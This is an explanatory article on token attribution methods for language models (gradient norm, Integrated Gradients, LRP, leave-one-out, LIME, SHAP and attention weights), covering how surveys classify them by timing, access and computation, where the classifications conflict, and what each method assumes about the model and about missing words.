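# How surveys classify token attribution methods for text models: computational cost, assumptions and contrastive explanations

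## What is a token attribution score?

A token attribution score is a number for how much one token of the input text contributed to a language model's output. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which these models process text. Token attribution methods explain an output by giving every input token a score. Developers use the scores to debug models and to look for shortcuts that a model has picked up from its training data. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores, and two methods often produce conflicting scores for the same prediction.

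Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for text models, illustrate the idea with a line from a film review: "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy". A sentiment model gives it a probability of 0.91 of being positive. An attribution for that prediction might look like this (the scores are invented):

| the | year | 's | best | and | most | unpredictable | comedy |
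|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.05 |

A positive score means that the token pushed the model towards "positive", a negative one that it pushed the other way. The same format works for a model that writes text. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the words "Can you stop the dog from", and the model continued with "barking". Again with invented numbers:

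| Can | you | stop | the | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The high score for "from" is realistic, although most people would probably have named "dog" as the reason for "barking". Yin and Neubig found that common methods usually put the most weight on the token right before the prediction. In this example, that token is "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing".

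### From text to logits and back

A network cannot do arithmetic on words, so it first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that stands for the token inside the network. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $x$ for the whole input. One run of the model from the embeddings to the output is a forward pass. It ends in logits, raw scores with one for each possible answer: two for the sentiment model, and tens of thousands for GPT-2, which has to score every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

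$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two labels, a probability of 0.91 for the positive label means that its logit is about 2.3 higher than the negative label's. The probabilities depend only on this difference, so adding 1 to both logits doesn't change them.

Every method below except attention weights needs a single number to explain, written $f(x)$ in the formulas. The model computes attention weights while producing its output, and they stay the same whichever answer one wants to explain. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the main methods into one notation, take $f$ to be the logit of the target, the label or token whose prediction is being explained. Madsen and colleagues use the probability for some methods and the logit for others, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the log-probability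 as a further option. The choice can change the scores. For example, a token that raises both sentiment logits by the same amount gets a positive score if $f$ is the logit for positive sentiment, but a score of zero if $f$ is the probability.

Because $f$ is one number, a score covers one class at one step of the output, as Madsen and colleagues point out. Longer outputs need a set of scores for each step. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, did this for an English-to-German translation system. Each German word piece got its own scores over the English input, with "und" mostly credited to "and" and "morgen" to "morning". *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, a method for current text-generating models that also scores the input again for each next-token logit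 and then combines the results across steps.

Several methods also need a backward pass. It starts from $f$ and works back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus until it reaches the embeddings. The result is the gradient, which gives for every number in every embedding the rate at which $f$ would change if that number changed slightly. One backward pass yields the gradients for all tokens together. The gradient for token $i$,

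$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

is a vector as long as the embedding, so a method still has to boil it down to one number per token.

### Scores from the backward pass

The **gradient norm** does this in the bluntest way, by adding up the absolute values of the entries:

$$S_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_1$$

The score measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's embedding. Some authors use a different norm, but any norm discards the sign. Madsen and colleagues note that the score therefore cannot distinguish a token that supports the label from one that counts against it.

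**Gradient × input** takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding instead, which brings the sign back:

$$S_i = g_i \cdot x_i$$

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, uses a linear model, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, to distinguish responsiveness from contribution. The gradient $w_i$ measures responsiveness, which is how much $y$ would change if $x_i$ changed. The product $w_i x_i$ measures contribution, which is how much of the current value of $y$ comes from $x_i$. A feature with a tiny weight and a huge value contributes a lot, but the gradient alone doesn't show this. Madsen and colleagues report the objection that the input value does not directly relate to the model, so multiplying by it may make the explanation less accurate.

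Both scores depend on the slope of $f$ at a single point, and that slope can be zero even when the token matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$ and staying flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, even though only $x$ could have caused the increase in $f$.

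Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, collects the slope along the whole way. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information (for text, they use embeddings made of zeros), and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$S_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in $f$. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps, which can be inaccurate if there are too few. Five steps in the example give 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers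 to check the sum and add steps if it is not close to $f(x) - f(x')$. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

Sarpong and Commey use another example, $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, which can stand for a model that responds only if two tokens appear together. Gradient × input gives each token a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives each token ½ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, but with the baseline $(1, 0)$ it gives the first token 0 and the second token 1. Both Integrated Gradients results are valid, and they differ because the second baseline already contains the first token, which leaves all the credit to the second.

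**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) also runs backwards through the network, but it passes down shares of the output where the other methods pass down slopes. The output starts with a relevance equal to $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then splits its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them sent:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

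Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$. If a neuron with relevance 6 received inputs of 3, 2 and 1, it passes back relevance of 3, 2 and 1. The process repeats layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings, and the sum of the relevance in each embedding is the token's score. The rule keeps the total relevance the same in every layer, but it works poorly when the denominator is close to zero. If a neuron with relevance 1 received inputs of 4 and −3.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the neuron passes back 40 and −39, which still add up to 1 but are not very informative. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to reduce this problem.

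LRP needs a rule for every type of layer, and its original rules don't cover some of the types in transformers, the networks behind current language models. AttnLRP adds rules for them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used AttnLRP to trace failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks. It found that a plain gradient method spread its scores more thinly over the prompt than AttnLRP did, and performed worse when the researchers tested the scores by altering the input.

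### Scores from taking tokens away

The remaining route to a score is to remove something and run the model again. **Leave-one-out**, also known as occlusion or erasure, does this for one token at a time:

$$S_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The term $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. Yin and Neubig set the token's embedding to zero; others delete the token or replace it with a mask. Of the eight formulas, this one is the easiest to explain to an outsider, because the score is how much the output drops when the token is removed.

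Leave-one-out fails when tokens affect the output jointly. Take the review "This movie is great. I love it." If either "great" or "love" is enough to make the model call the review positive, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero. If the model is instead $f = x_1 x_2$, removing either token reduces the output to zero, so both get full credit. Lyu and colleagues write that leave-one-out captures the contributions of single features but cannot handle interactions between them.

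**LIME** (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many different subsets of tokens and fits a simple model to the results. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens stay, and $x_z$ the text that remains. LIME draws a sample of such masks, runs the model on each and solves

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\, \big( f(x_z) - w_0 - w \cdot z \big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

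The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for texts closer to the original. The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of token $i$, which is roughly how much the token's presence adds to $f$ in the neighbourhood of this text. The last term pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, so only a few tokens have nonzero scores. Madsen and colleagues write the formula with logistic regression instead of linear regression. The result depends heavily on which neighbours the program samples, and a linear fit can be poor. Lyu and colleagues observe that if the border between two labels is a circle and the text lies inside it, no straight line describes the model's behaviour around the text.

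**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. The players here are tokens, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present:

$$S_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens. The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average change in the output when token $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the tokens can be added one by one. This avoids both of leave-one-out's failures. In the film review where "great" or "love" would be enough alone, whichever is added first gets the credit, so each gets half on average. In the model $f = x_1 x_2$, the credit goes to whichever is added last, and each again gets half.

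The price is the number of subsets, which doubles with every extra token. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate the values, and its general-purpose member, KernelSHAP, turns out to be a close relative of LIME. It fits the same kind of linear model without the penalty, and weights the masks by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens that stay. For the eight-token comedy sentence, a mask that keeps one token or seven weighs 20 times as much as a mask that keeps four. With these weights and all possible masks, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values; with a sample of masks they are estimates.

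These methods are all still in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* used LIME, occlusion, gradient × input and a gradient-based version of SHAP as baselines on six large language models.

### Attention weights

Transformers produce something that already looks like an attribution. In each attention layer, every position in the text builds its new representation as a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and the weights add up to 1:

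$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The layer computes the "query" $q_i$ of position $i$ and the "key" $k_j$ of position $j$, both vectors of length $d$, from the current representations of those positions. The weight $a_{ij}$ is position $j$'s share of the mixture at position $i$. To score the tokens behind a next-token prediction, one takes the weights at the last position, usually averaged over the many parallel attention units in a layer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) included such scores in its tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, along with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to follow information from the input to the top layer.

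Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain anything. Lyu and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. First, by the later layers each position has mixed in information from its neighbours, so a high weight on the position of "dog" isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself. Second, a single layer shows only part of the computation from input to output (rollout is an attempt to fix this). Third, the design of attention doesn't guarantee that a large weight has a large effect on the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier raised a related point about older recurrent networks, in which a token could influence the output through the network's memory without passing through attention.

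### Saliency, faithfulness and plausibility

Papers often call these scores "saliency", in either a narrow or a broad sense. Sarpong and Commey reserve "saliency map" for the raw gradient, while others apply it to any method that uses a backward pass. Yin and Neubig also use "saliency scores" for leave-one-out. Lyu and colleagues argue for the broad sense, in which saliency means any explanation that gives each input feature an importance score, however the score was computed. That convention seems more sensible, since a reader who sees coloured words cannot tell which formula produced the colours.

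The reader also cannot tell from the colours whether they are right. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used, and plausible if it convinces people. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that produced a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The researchers trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender for its predictions. Anyone who inspected the attention weights would have thought the model ignored gender, and might have approved it for use.

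The reverse can happen too. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the scores marked "charles" as a reason to expect a yes or no. The researchers took this absurd-looking result as a sign that the model had learned a spurious association. They may well be right, but an odd-looking score alone doesn't rule out an error in the explanation.

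Researchers therefore test faithfulness without human judgments, most often by removing the tokens with the highest scores and measuring how far the output falls. Such tests don't rest on a settled formal definition, and they can also mislead. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a method's result can improve merely because the altered text keeps more information.

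Readers can misread a token attribution score even when it is perfectly faithful to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short reviews each, with randomly assigned scores as colours behind the words, and asked how important a given word had been to the model. The answers depended partly on the colours, but also on factors such as word length. Short words got lower ratings, even though the colour alone showed the importance. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

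### Three questions for choosing a method

Someone choosing among the eight methods will want to know how many forward and backward passes one explanation takes, and whether that is practical for a long prompt or for thousands of them. Attention weights are a by-product of a pass that the model makes anyway, while exact Shapley values require too much computation for all but the shortest texts.

Token attribution methods differ in what they assume. Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP can work from the model's outputs alone, whereas the others need access to its inner workings, which the providers of many commercial models do not give. Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values also depend on how one represents a missing token, and every method except attention weights needs a single number to explain.

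Methods also differ in whether they can explain why the model produced one output instead of another. In the GPT-2 example, a high score for "from" explains the "-ing" but not why the dog was "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". A contrastive explanation compares the target, "barking", with one of these alternatives, called the foil. Yin and Neubig found that the word that mattered depended on the foil, with "dog" favouring "barking" over "crying" and "stop" favouring it over "walking".

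## How do surveys group the methods?

Surveys usually group token attribution methods by when they produce the explanation, what information they use, or how they calculate their scores. They seldom group them by cost, by the tasks they suit or by whether they can compare two outputs. The usual criteria produce different groupings, so the same method can be "self-explaining" in one survey and "post hoc" in another.

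### When the explanation arises

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 papers from the previous seven years of the main language-processing conferences in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, and classified explanations in two ways. An explanation is local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour in general. It is self-explaining if it arises as part of making the prediction and post hoc if it requires a further operation afterwards. Of the 50 papers, 46 offer local explanations, 35 of them self-explaining and 11 post hoc. The survey's example of a local self-explaining approach is attention, because the model computes the weights as part of making the prediction. Its example of a local post-hoc approach is LIME, which fits a second model after the prediction.

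Token scores are always local, so this grid can separate token attribution methods only by whether they are self-explaining or post hoc. Danilevsky and colleagues found that the grid left out important characteristics, so they also classified papers by explanation technique. Feature importance, which includes token scores, accounts for 29 papers. Another eight use a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. The rest explain a prediction through similar examples, the steps that led to it, or rules and programs. They classify LIME as a surrogate model rather than feature importance, although it also gives the user scores for words.

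The survey classifies papers rather than methods. At least two reviewers analysed each paper, and each paper was labelled with its main category for every aspect. An operation such as taking the gradient can therefore appear in several categories, and both gradients and LRP appear under self-explaining as well as post hoc approaches. The labels can't have been easy to assign, since the text cites a 2018 paper by Poerner and colleagues as an example of LRP for feature importance, while the summary table lists the same paper under surrogate models. The survey gives a good overview of what researchers were doing up to 2020, but it is awkward to use for looking up a single method.

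Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, used the same grid, placing Gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention in the self-explaining row and LIME and SHAP in the post-hoc row. Their definitions differ from those of Danilevsky and colleagues. A self-explaining method relies on the model's internal structure or on the process of computing the output, and a post-hoc method needs only inputs and outputs. The distinction therefore depends on what the method needs access to, rather than on when the explanation is produced. The table doesn't fully follow this definition, since the post-hoc row includes MiCE, which, as Balkır and colleagues note, uses the model's gradients to generate changed inputs.

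Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, also distinguish post-hoc from "in-built" methods, but they mainly group methods by whether they identify important input features, explain the prediction in natural language, or probe the model's internal states. They split the methods for finding important features into rationale extraction, input perturbation, attribution methods and attention weights. A rationale is a short passage that should be enough to make the prediction. In their example, a model extracted separate passages about a beer's appearance, smell and taste from a review. Rationales include or exclude each word rather than giving it a graded score.

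Luo and colleagues divide the methods into four groups, including attribution, perturbation and attention. Most other authors use "attribution" for all methods that score input features.

### What information the method uses

Madsen and colleagues restrict their survey to post-hoc methods and arrange them in a grid. The rows go by what the user gets to see, starting with input features and becoming more abstract: adversarial examples, influential training examples, counterfactuals, explanations in natural language, and finally statements about a whole class or the whole model. They expect the more abstract explanations to be easier to understand but less faithful. All token scores are in the row for input features, so only the columns separate them. The columns go by the information that a method uses:

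- **Black-box:** the method only runs the model (SHAP).
- **Dataset:** it also has the training and validation data (LIME, and Anchors, which returns a short list of decisive words without scores).
- **Gradient:** it computes the model's gradient (the gradient norm and Integrated Gradients).
- **Embeddings:** it uses the matrix of word embeddings.
- **White-box:** it knows all weights and operations, but does not depend on a particular architecture.
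- **Model-specific:** it depends on the architecture (attention, as an example of an "intrinsic" method outside the survey's main scope).

The columns are ordered from less information to more, though Madsen and colleagues call this order inexact. They do not count needing a differentiable model or an embedding matrix as a constraint, since neural text models usually have both. That is reasonable for researchers who have the model on their own computer. But the step from black-box to gradient matters most for a customer of a commercial provider, who sees only the returned text and perhaps some probabilities.

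Neither LRP nor leave-one-out appears in the grid. By the column definitions, LRP would be a white-box method because it needs the weights and a rule for every operation. AttnLRP, which has special rules for transformers, is closer to model-specific. Leave-one-out would be a black-box method if it deletes the token from the text. If it instead sets the token's embedding to zero, as Yin and Neubig did, it needs access to the model's internals and would no longer be black-box.

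### How the method calculates its scores

Lyu and colleagues group methods into five families by how they produce an explanation. The usual token attribution methods belong to three of these families. The other two are mostly unrelated to token scores. Similarity-based methods explain a prediction through similar training examples, and self-explanatory models produce an explanation together with the prediction, often as text.

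Attention weights fall under the analysis of model-internal structures. The gradient norm, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP are backpropagation-based methods, which Lyu and colleagues further divide into gradient methods, which follow the standard rules of calculus, and propagation methods, which use their own rules. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP belong to "counterfactual intervention", which involves changing something and observing the effect on the prediction. The change can be to the input or to the model's internal representations, and it can either erase something or give it a different value. This family even includes influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a training example had been absent.

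A table gives five properties of each family: time (post hoc or built-in), model accessibility (black-box or white-box), scope (local or global), the unit of the explanation (for example features or concepts) and its form (for example importance scores or natural language). Lyu and colleagues introduced these properties because many earlier taxonomies mixed them up. Some listed example-based, local and global explanations as three classes, although an explanation can be both example-based and local.

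The properties are clear, but they do little to distinguish token attribution methods from one another. All three relevant families are post hoc and can explain single predictions, explain them in terms of input features and produce importance scores. They differ mainly in model accessibility, which is listed as "black-box, white-box" for counterfactual intervention and "white-box" for the other two. Because that entry covers a whole family, readers need another source to learn that LIME can work without the model's internals while erasing a neuron requires access to them.

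Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, describe a Python library for explaining models that generate text. It isn't a survey, but anyone who uses the library has to choose from its menu, which has three groups of methods:

- **Gradient-based:** gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and a variant of Integrated Gradients.
- **Internals-based:** attention weights.
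- **Perturbation-based:** LIME and occlusion (that is, leave-one-out).

These groups closely match Lyu and colleagues' three families. Attention is kept separate for a practical reason. Sarti and colleagues note that internals-based scores differ from gradient-based ones in granularity. A program has to reduce each token's gradient to one number, whereas an attention weight already belongs to a pair of positions in the text.

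### Surveys of large language models

Several newer surveys cover large language models in general and group methods by other criteria. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) divides its subject into two major paradigms. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) proposes a standard taxonomy by architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT turn a text into internal representations, for instance to classify it. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 continue a text. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 read one text and write another, as in translation.

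Sorting methods by architecture helps readers who already have a model and want to know what others have tried on it. But it gives no basis for choosing between Integrated Gradients and LIME, which both work on all three architectures.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on decoder-only models. It introduces techniques for analysing their inner workings and ends with an overview of the mechanisms researchers have found. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) covers methods ranging from inherently interpretable models to large language models, and includes work that uses a language model to explain other systems. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey focuses much more on token scores and uses a single notation for the main methods.

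### The same method under different labels

The table shows where five of the schemes put seven methods. A dash means that the scheme does not place the method.

| Method | Danilevsky and colleagues | Balkır and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Sarti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | mostly self-explaining | self-explaining | intrinsic | model-internal structures (post hoc) | internals |
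| Gradient | self-explaining and post hoc | self-explaining | gradient (post hoc) | backpropagation (post hoc) | gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | – | self-explaining | gradient (post hoc) | backpropagation (post hoc) | gradient |
| LRP | self-explaining and post hoc | – | – | backpropagation (post hoc) | – |
| Leave-one-out | – | – | – | counterfactual intervention (post hoc) | perturbation |
| LIME | surrogate model (post hoc) | post hoc | dataset (post hoc) | counterfactual intervention (post hoc) | perturbation |
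| SHAP | – | post hoc | black-box (post hoc) | counterfactual intervention (post hoc) | gradient (GradientSHAP) |

Surveys disagree about how to classify attention because they use different criteria. They agree that the attention weights exist as soon as the model has made its prediction. If the weights are the explanation, it arises with the prediction, and attention is self-explaining. Lyu and colleagues define a post-hoc explanation as one in which an external method explains the predictions of an opaque model. That definition fits a heat map that an analyst draws from the weights afterwards.

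The label doesn't change how the scores are computed, but "self-explaining" and "intrinsic" sound like a guarantee that the explanation is right. Researchers have disagreed about whether attention provides correct explanations. Lyu and colleagues describe how Jain and Wallace (2019) constructed attention weights that differed as much as possible from a model's own and still led to practically the same prediction. In one negative film review, the altered weights shifted attention from "waste" and "asking" to "myself" and "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that a trained model would probably never arrive at such weights by itself, and that models seldom did even when pushed toward them. Madsen and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, conclude that one has to verify a claim of inherent interpretability before relying on it.

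The surveys differ only in terminology on gradient methods, but this conflict is the one most likely to cause trouble. Madsen and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues call a method post hoc if it explains a model that already exists, whatever access it needs. Balkır and colleagues use the term to mean model-agnostic. A developer with access only to a provider's interface could read in one survey that post-hoc methods need only inputs and outputs, read in another that Integrated Gradients is post hoc, and wrongly conclude that it will run, even though it needs the gradient. To translate between the schemes, one can read "self-explaining" in the table by Balkır and colleagues roughly as "white-box".

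Surveys place SHAP in different groups because the name covers several algorithms. Madsen and colleagues classify KernelSHAP as black-box because it needs only the model's outputs. Sarti and colleagues offer GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to approximate the same kind of values. Both placements are correct, but readers can't tell from a survey entry that just reads "SHAP" which kind of access the method needs. Madsen and colleagues also see SHAP as lying between post-hoc and intrinsic methods, because KernelSHAP needs masked texts to be valid inputs and some models cannot handle them without special training.

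Surveys group LIME differently both because they use different criteria and because they describe different variants. "Dataset" describes the information a method uses and "perturbation" describes what it does, so a method can easily be both. Whether LIME needs a dataset depends on how it finds neighbouring texts. Madsen and colleagues write that the original version represented texts as bags of words, which ignore word order, and compared them by cosine distance, while later work masked words of the input. Lyu and colleagues describe even the original version as masking words. A version that masks words needs only the text and the model, and would belong next to KernelSHAP in the black-box column.

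The schemes conflict less over LRP, mainly because so few include it. Danilevsky and colleagues put it in several cells for the reason given above, and some of the papers in those cells used LRP to find similar examples instead of scoring words. There is a minor difference in terminology over DeepLIFT, a related method that passes relevance back through the layers as LRP does but measures it against a baseline. Lyu and colleagues class it as a propagation method and expressly not a gradient method, while Sarti and colleagues list it as gradient-based.

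Leave-one-out has more names than any other method. Sarti and colleagues call it occlusion and count it as perturbation. When Lyu and colleagues sort interventions by operation, they call removing a token "erasure" and use "perturbation" only for changing its value, such as replacing "great" with "OK". In their discussion of faithfulness tests, however, they count removal as perturbation too and treat leave-one-out as a perturbation-based method. Danilevsky and colleagues define input perturbation as generating random variations of the input and training an explainable model on them, as LIME does. Leave-one-out would not be a perturbation method under this definition, because it trains no second model.

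### Counterfactual, contrastive, white-box

These three words cause confusion even between surveys that agree about the methods. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and this example helps distinguish the first two words.

Suppose removing "dog" from the prompt lowers the probability of "barking". Lyu and colleagues would call this a counterfactual intervention, even if "barking" is still the most likely word. For Balkır and colleagues, a counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that changes the model's output, which here would be a prompt edited just enough that the model writes another word, such as "crying". Madsen and colleagues likewise list counterfactuals in a separate row, far from LIME and SHAP. A contrastive explanation, as Yin and Neubig use the term, identifies which words in the unchanged prompt favoured "barking" over "crying".

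Madsen and colleagues also use the word "contrastive", but not in the same sense as Yin and Neubig. They call adversarial examples contrastive because these explain a prediction by comparing the input with another one, whereas token scores concern only the original input. Yin and Neubig compare two outputs for the same input, a target and a foil. Readers who confuse the two senses could wrongly conclude that token scores can never compare a target with a foil.

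"White-box" has even more meanings. Danilevsky and colleagues apply it to models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees. Lyu and colleagues apply it to explanation methods that can see inside the model, and elsewhere to tests of faithfulness in which the correct explanation is known in advance. Madsen and colleagues use the term more narrowly than either survey does, because their grid has a separate column for methods that use only the gradient. They note that others use "white-box" for intrinsically interpretable models, but they find the term slightly misleading because often only part of such a model is transparent.

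### Cost, task and contrast

The next table shows where each scheme covers the questions that matter for choosing a method. "Prose" means that the survey comments on the question in its text but not in its classification. A dash means that the classification has no place for the question.

| Scheme | Access to the model | Cost | Task | Target and foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | prose | prose | prose | – |
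| Luo and colleagues | prose | – | prose | – |
| Madsen and colleagues | table columns | prose | prose | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | table column | prose | prose | – |
| Balkır and colleagues | table rows | – | prose | – |
| Sarti and colleagues | implied by the groups | prose | prose | table entry |

None of the six papers classifies methods by cost, task and contrast together. Sarti and colleagues come closest, including contrast in their table and cost and task in the text.

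The surveys cover computational cost unevenly. Danilevsky and colleagues mention that standard software computes a gradient with a single call. Madsen and colleagues discuss cost mainly where it is prohibitive, as with exact Shapley values. *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for large language models, warns in general terms that SHAP becomes less practical as models grow. Only Lyu and colleagues rank whole families of methods, in a footnote. They say that counterfactual intervention generally requires the most computation, analysis of internal structures the least, and backpropagation an amount in between. They add that costs form a continuum, which may be why no survey has a table column for them. The number of model runs for LIME, for example, depends on how many masks the user samples, so a table would need a formula in each cell instead of a label.

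Luo and colleagues suggest starting with four questions, one of which is how much time the user will have to understand the explanation. This differs from computational cost, because a method can need little computation and still produce an explanation that takes a long time to understand, or the reverse. The other schemes don't account for the user's time either.

Most surveys also don't group methods by task. Madsen and colleagues explain that they take their running examples from sentiment classification because most methods apply to problems in which a text gets a single label. They try to note which problems each method suits, but only in the entries for individual methods. Lyu and colleagues list the field's focus on a few task formats as an open challenge. Sarti and colleagues wrote their library for text generation, so the task determines which methods it includes.

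One reason the surveys have no category for contrast is that those by Danilevsky and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Madsen and colleagues first appeared before Yin and Neubig's 2022 paper. Lyu and colleagues cite the paper, but only as promising progress towards explaining tasks other than classification. In Inseq, users choose the quantity to explain separately from the attribution method, and the comparison of target and foil is one of several quantities available.

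The 2025 Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy for image models has an axis for whether an explanation is pointwise (about one output alone) or contrastive.

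## What does each method assume about the model and about a missing word?

A token attribution method requires a certain level of access to the model, and its scores are meaningful only if its assumptions about missing words are reasonable. A user with little access often has to make stronger assumptions about missing words. For example, someone who sees only the model's outputs must change the text and run the model again, sometimes on a text that nobody would write.

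### Access to the model

| What the user can do | Methods this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Send a text and read the answer | leave-one-out by deletion, LIME and KernelSHAP, with estimated probabilities |
| Read the probabilities of the possible outputs | the same three, without the estimation |
| Change embeddings, or stop the model from attending to a token | the same three, with other ways of removing a token |
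| Read internal states | attention weights |
| Compute gradients | gradient norm, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP |
| Rewrite the backward pass | LRP |

Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP need a number to explain, and a provider that returns only text doesn't supply one. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the user can send the same review 100 times and count how often the answer is "positive". The standard error of this estimate is 5 percentage points when the true probability is near one half, and the standard error of the difference between two versions of the text is about 7 points. If a token changes the probability by 3 points, the user needs over 2,000 runs of each version for the effect to be twice its standard error.

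Access to the probabilities removes this problem. It still doesn't reveal the logits, so the user has to explain a probability or a log-probability.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention weights and gradients both require access to the model's internals. A user who can read attention weights can therefore usually compute gradients too. LRP requires more work, because someone has to write a backward pass with a rule for each type of layer. Sarpong and Commey describe one case where this work is unnecessary. If a network, unlike a transformer, uses only ReLU units and has no bias terms (constants added inside a layer), the common LRP variant with a small constant in the denominator gives essentially the same scores as gradient × input.

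### Five choices behind a score

Two people with the same access to the model can still compute different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace these differences to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. Their examples come mainly from images and tabular data, but each choice has a counterpart in text.

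The **value function** gives the model's output for any subset of the tokens, so it has to define what replaces the missing ones. A single-reference value function replaces every missing token with the same stand-in, such as a mask token. An interventional one draws replacement words independently of the remaining words. A conditional one draws words that fit the remaining text.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for any text containing "Francisco" and 0 for all others. Suppose also that the word after "San" is "Francisco" 90 percent of the time, and that "Francisco" rarely occurs elsewhere. For the text "San Francisco", interventional Shapley values are about 0 for "San" and about 1 for "Francisco". With a conditional value function, "San" alone has a value of 0.9, because the missing word after it is probably "Francisco". The Shapley values become 0.45 and 0.55, even though the model ignores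 "San".

Interventional values describe what the model uses, while conditional values describe what each word reveals about the likely output. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional values for debugging. They note that other researchers prefer conditional values for some purposes, because computing interventional values involves running the model on word combinations that never occur, such as "San" followed by a random word.

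The **reference** is the input that a method compares the text with. Integrated Gradients needs an explicit one, while gradient × input implicitly uses zeros. For text, the reference can be zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens or another sentence. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any token that is the same in the text and the reference. With "The film was terrible" as the reference for "The film was great", "great" gets all the attribution and "film" gets none, even if changing "film" to "meal" would change the model's output.

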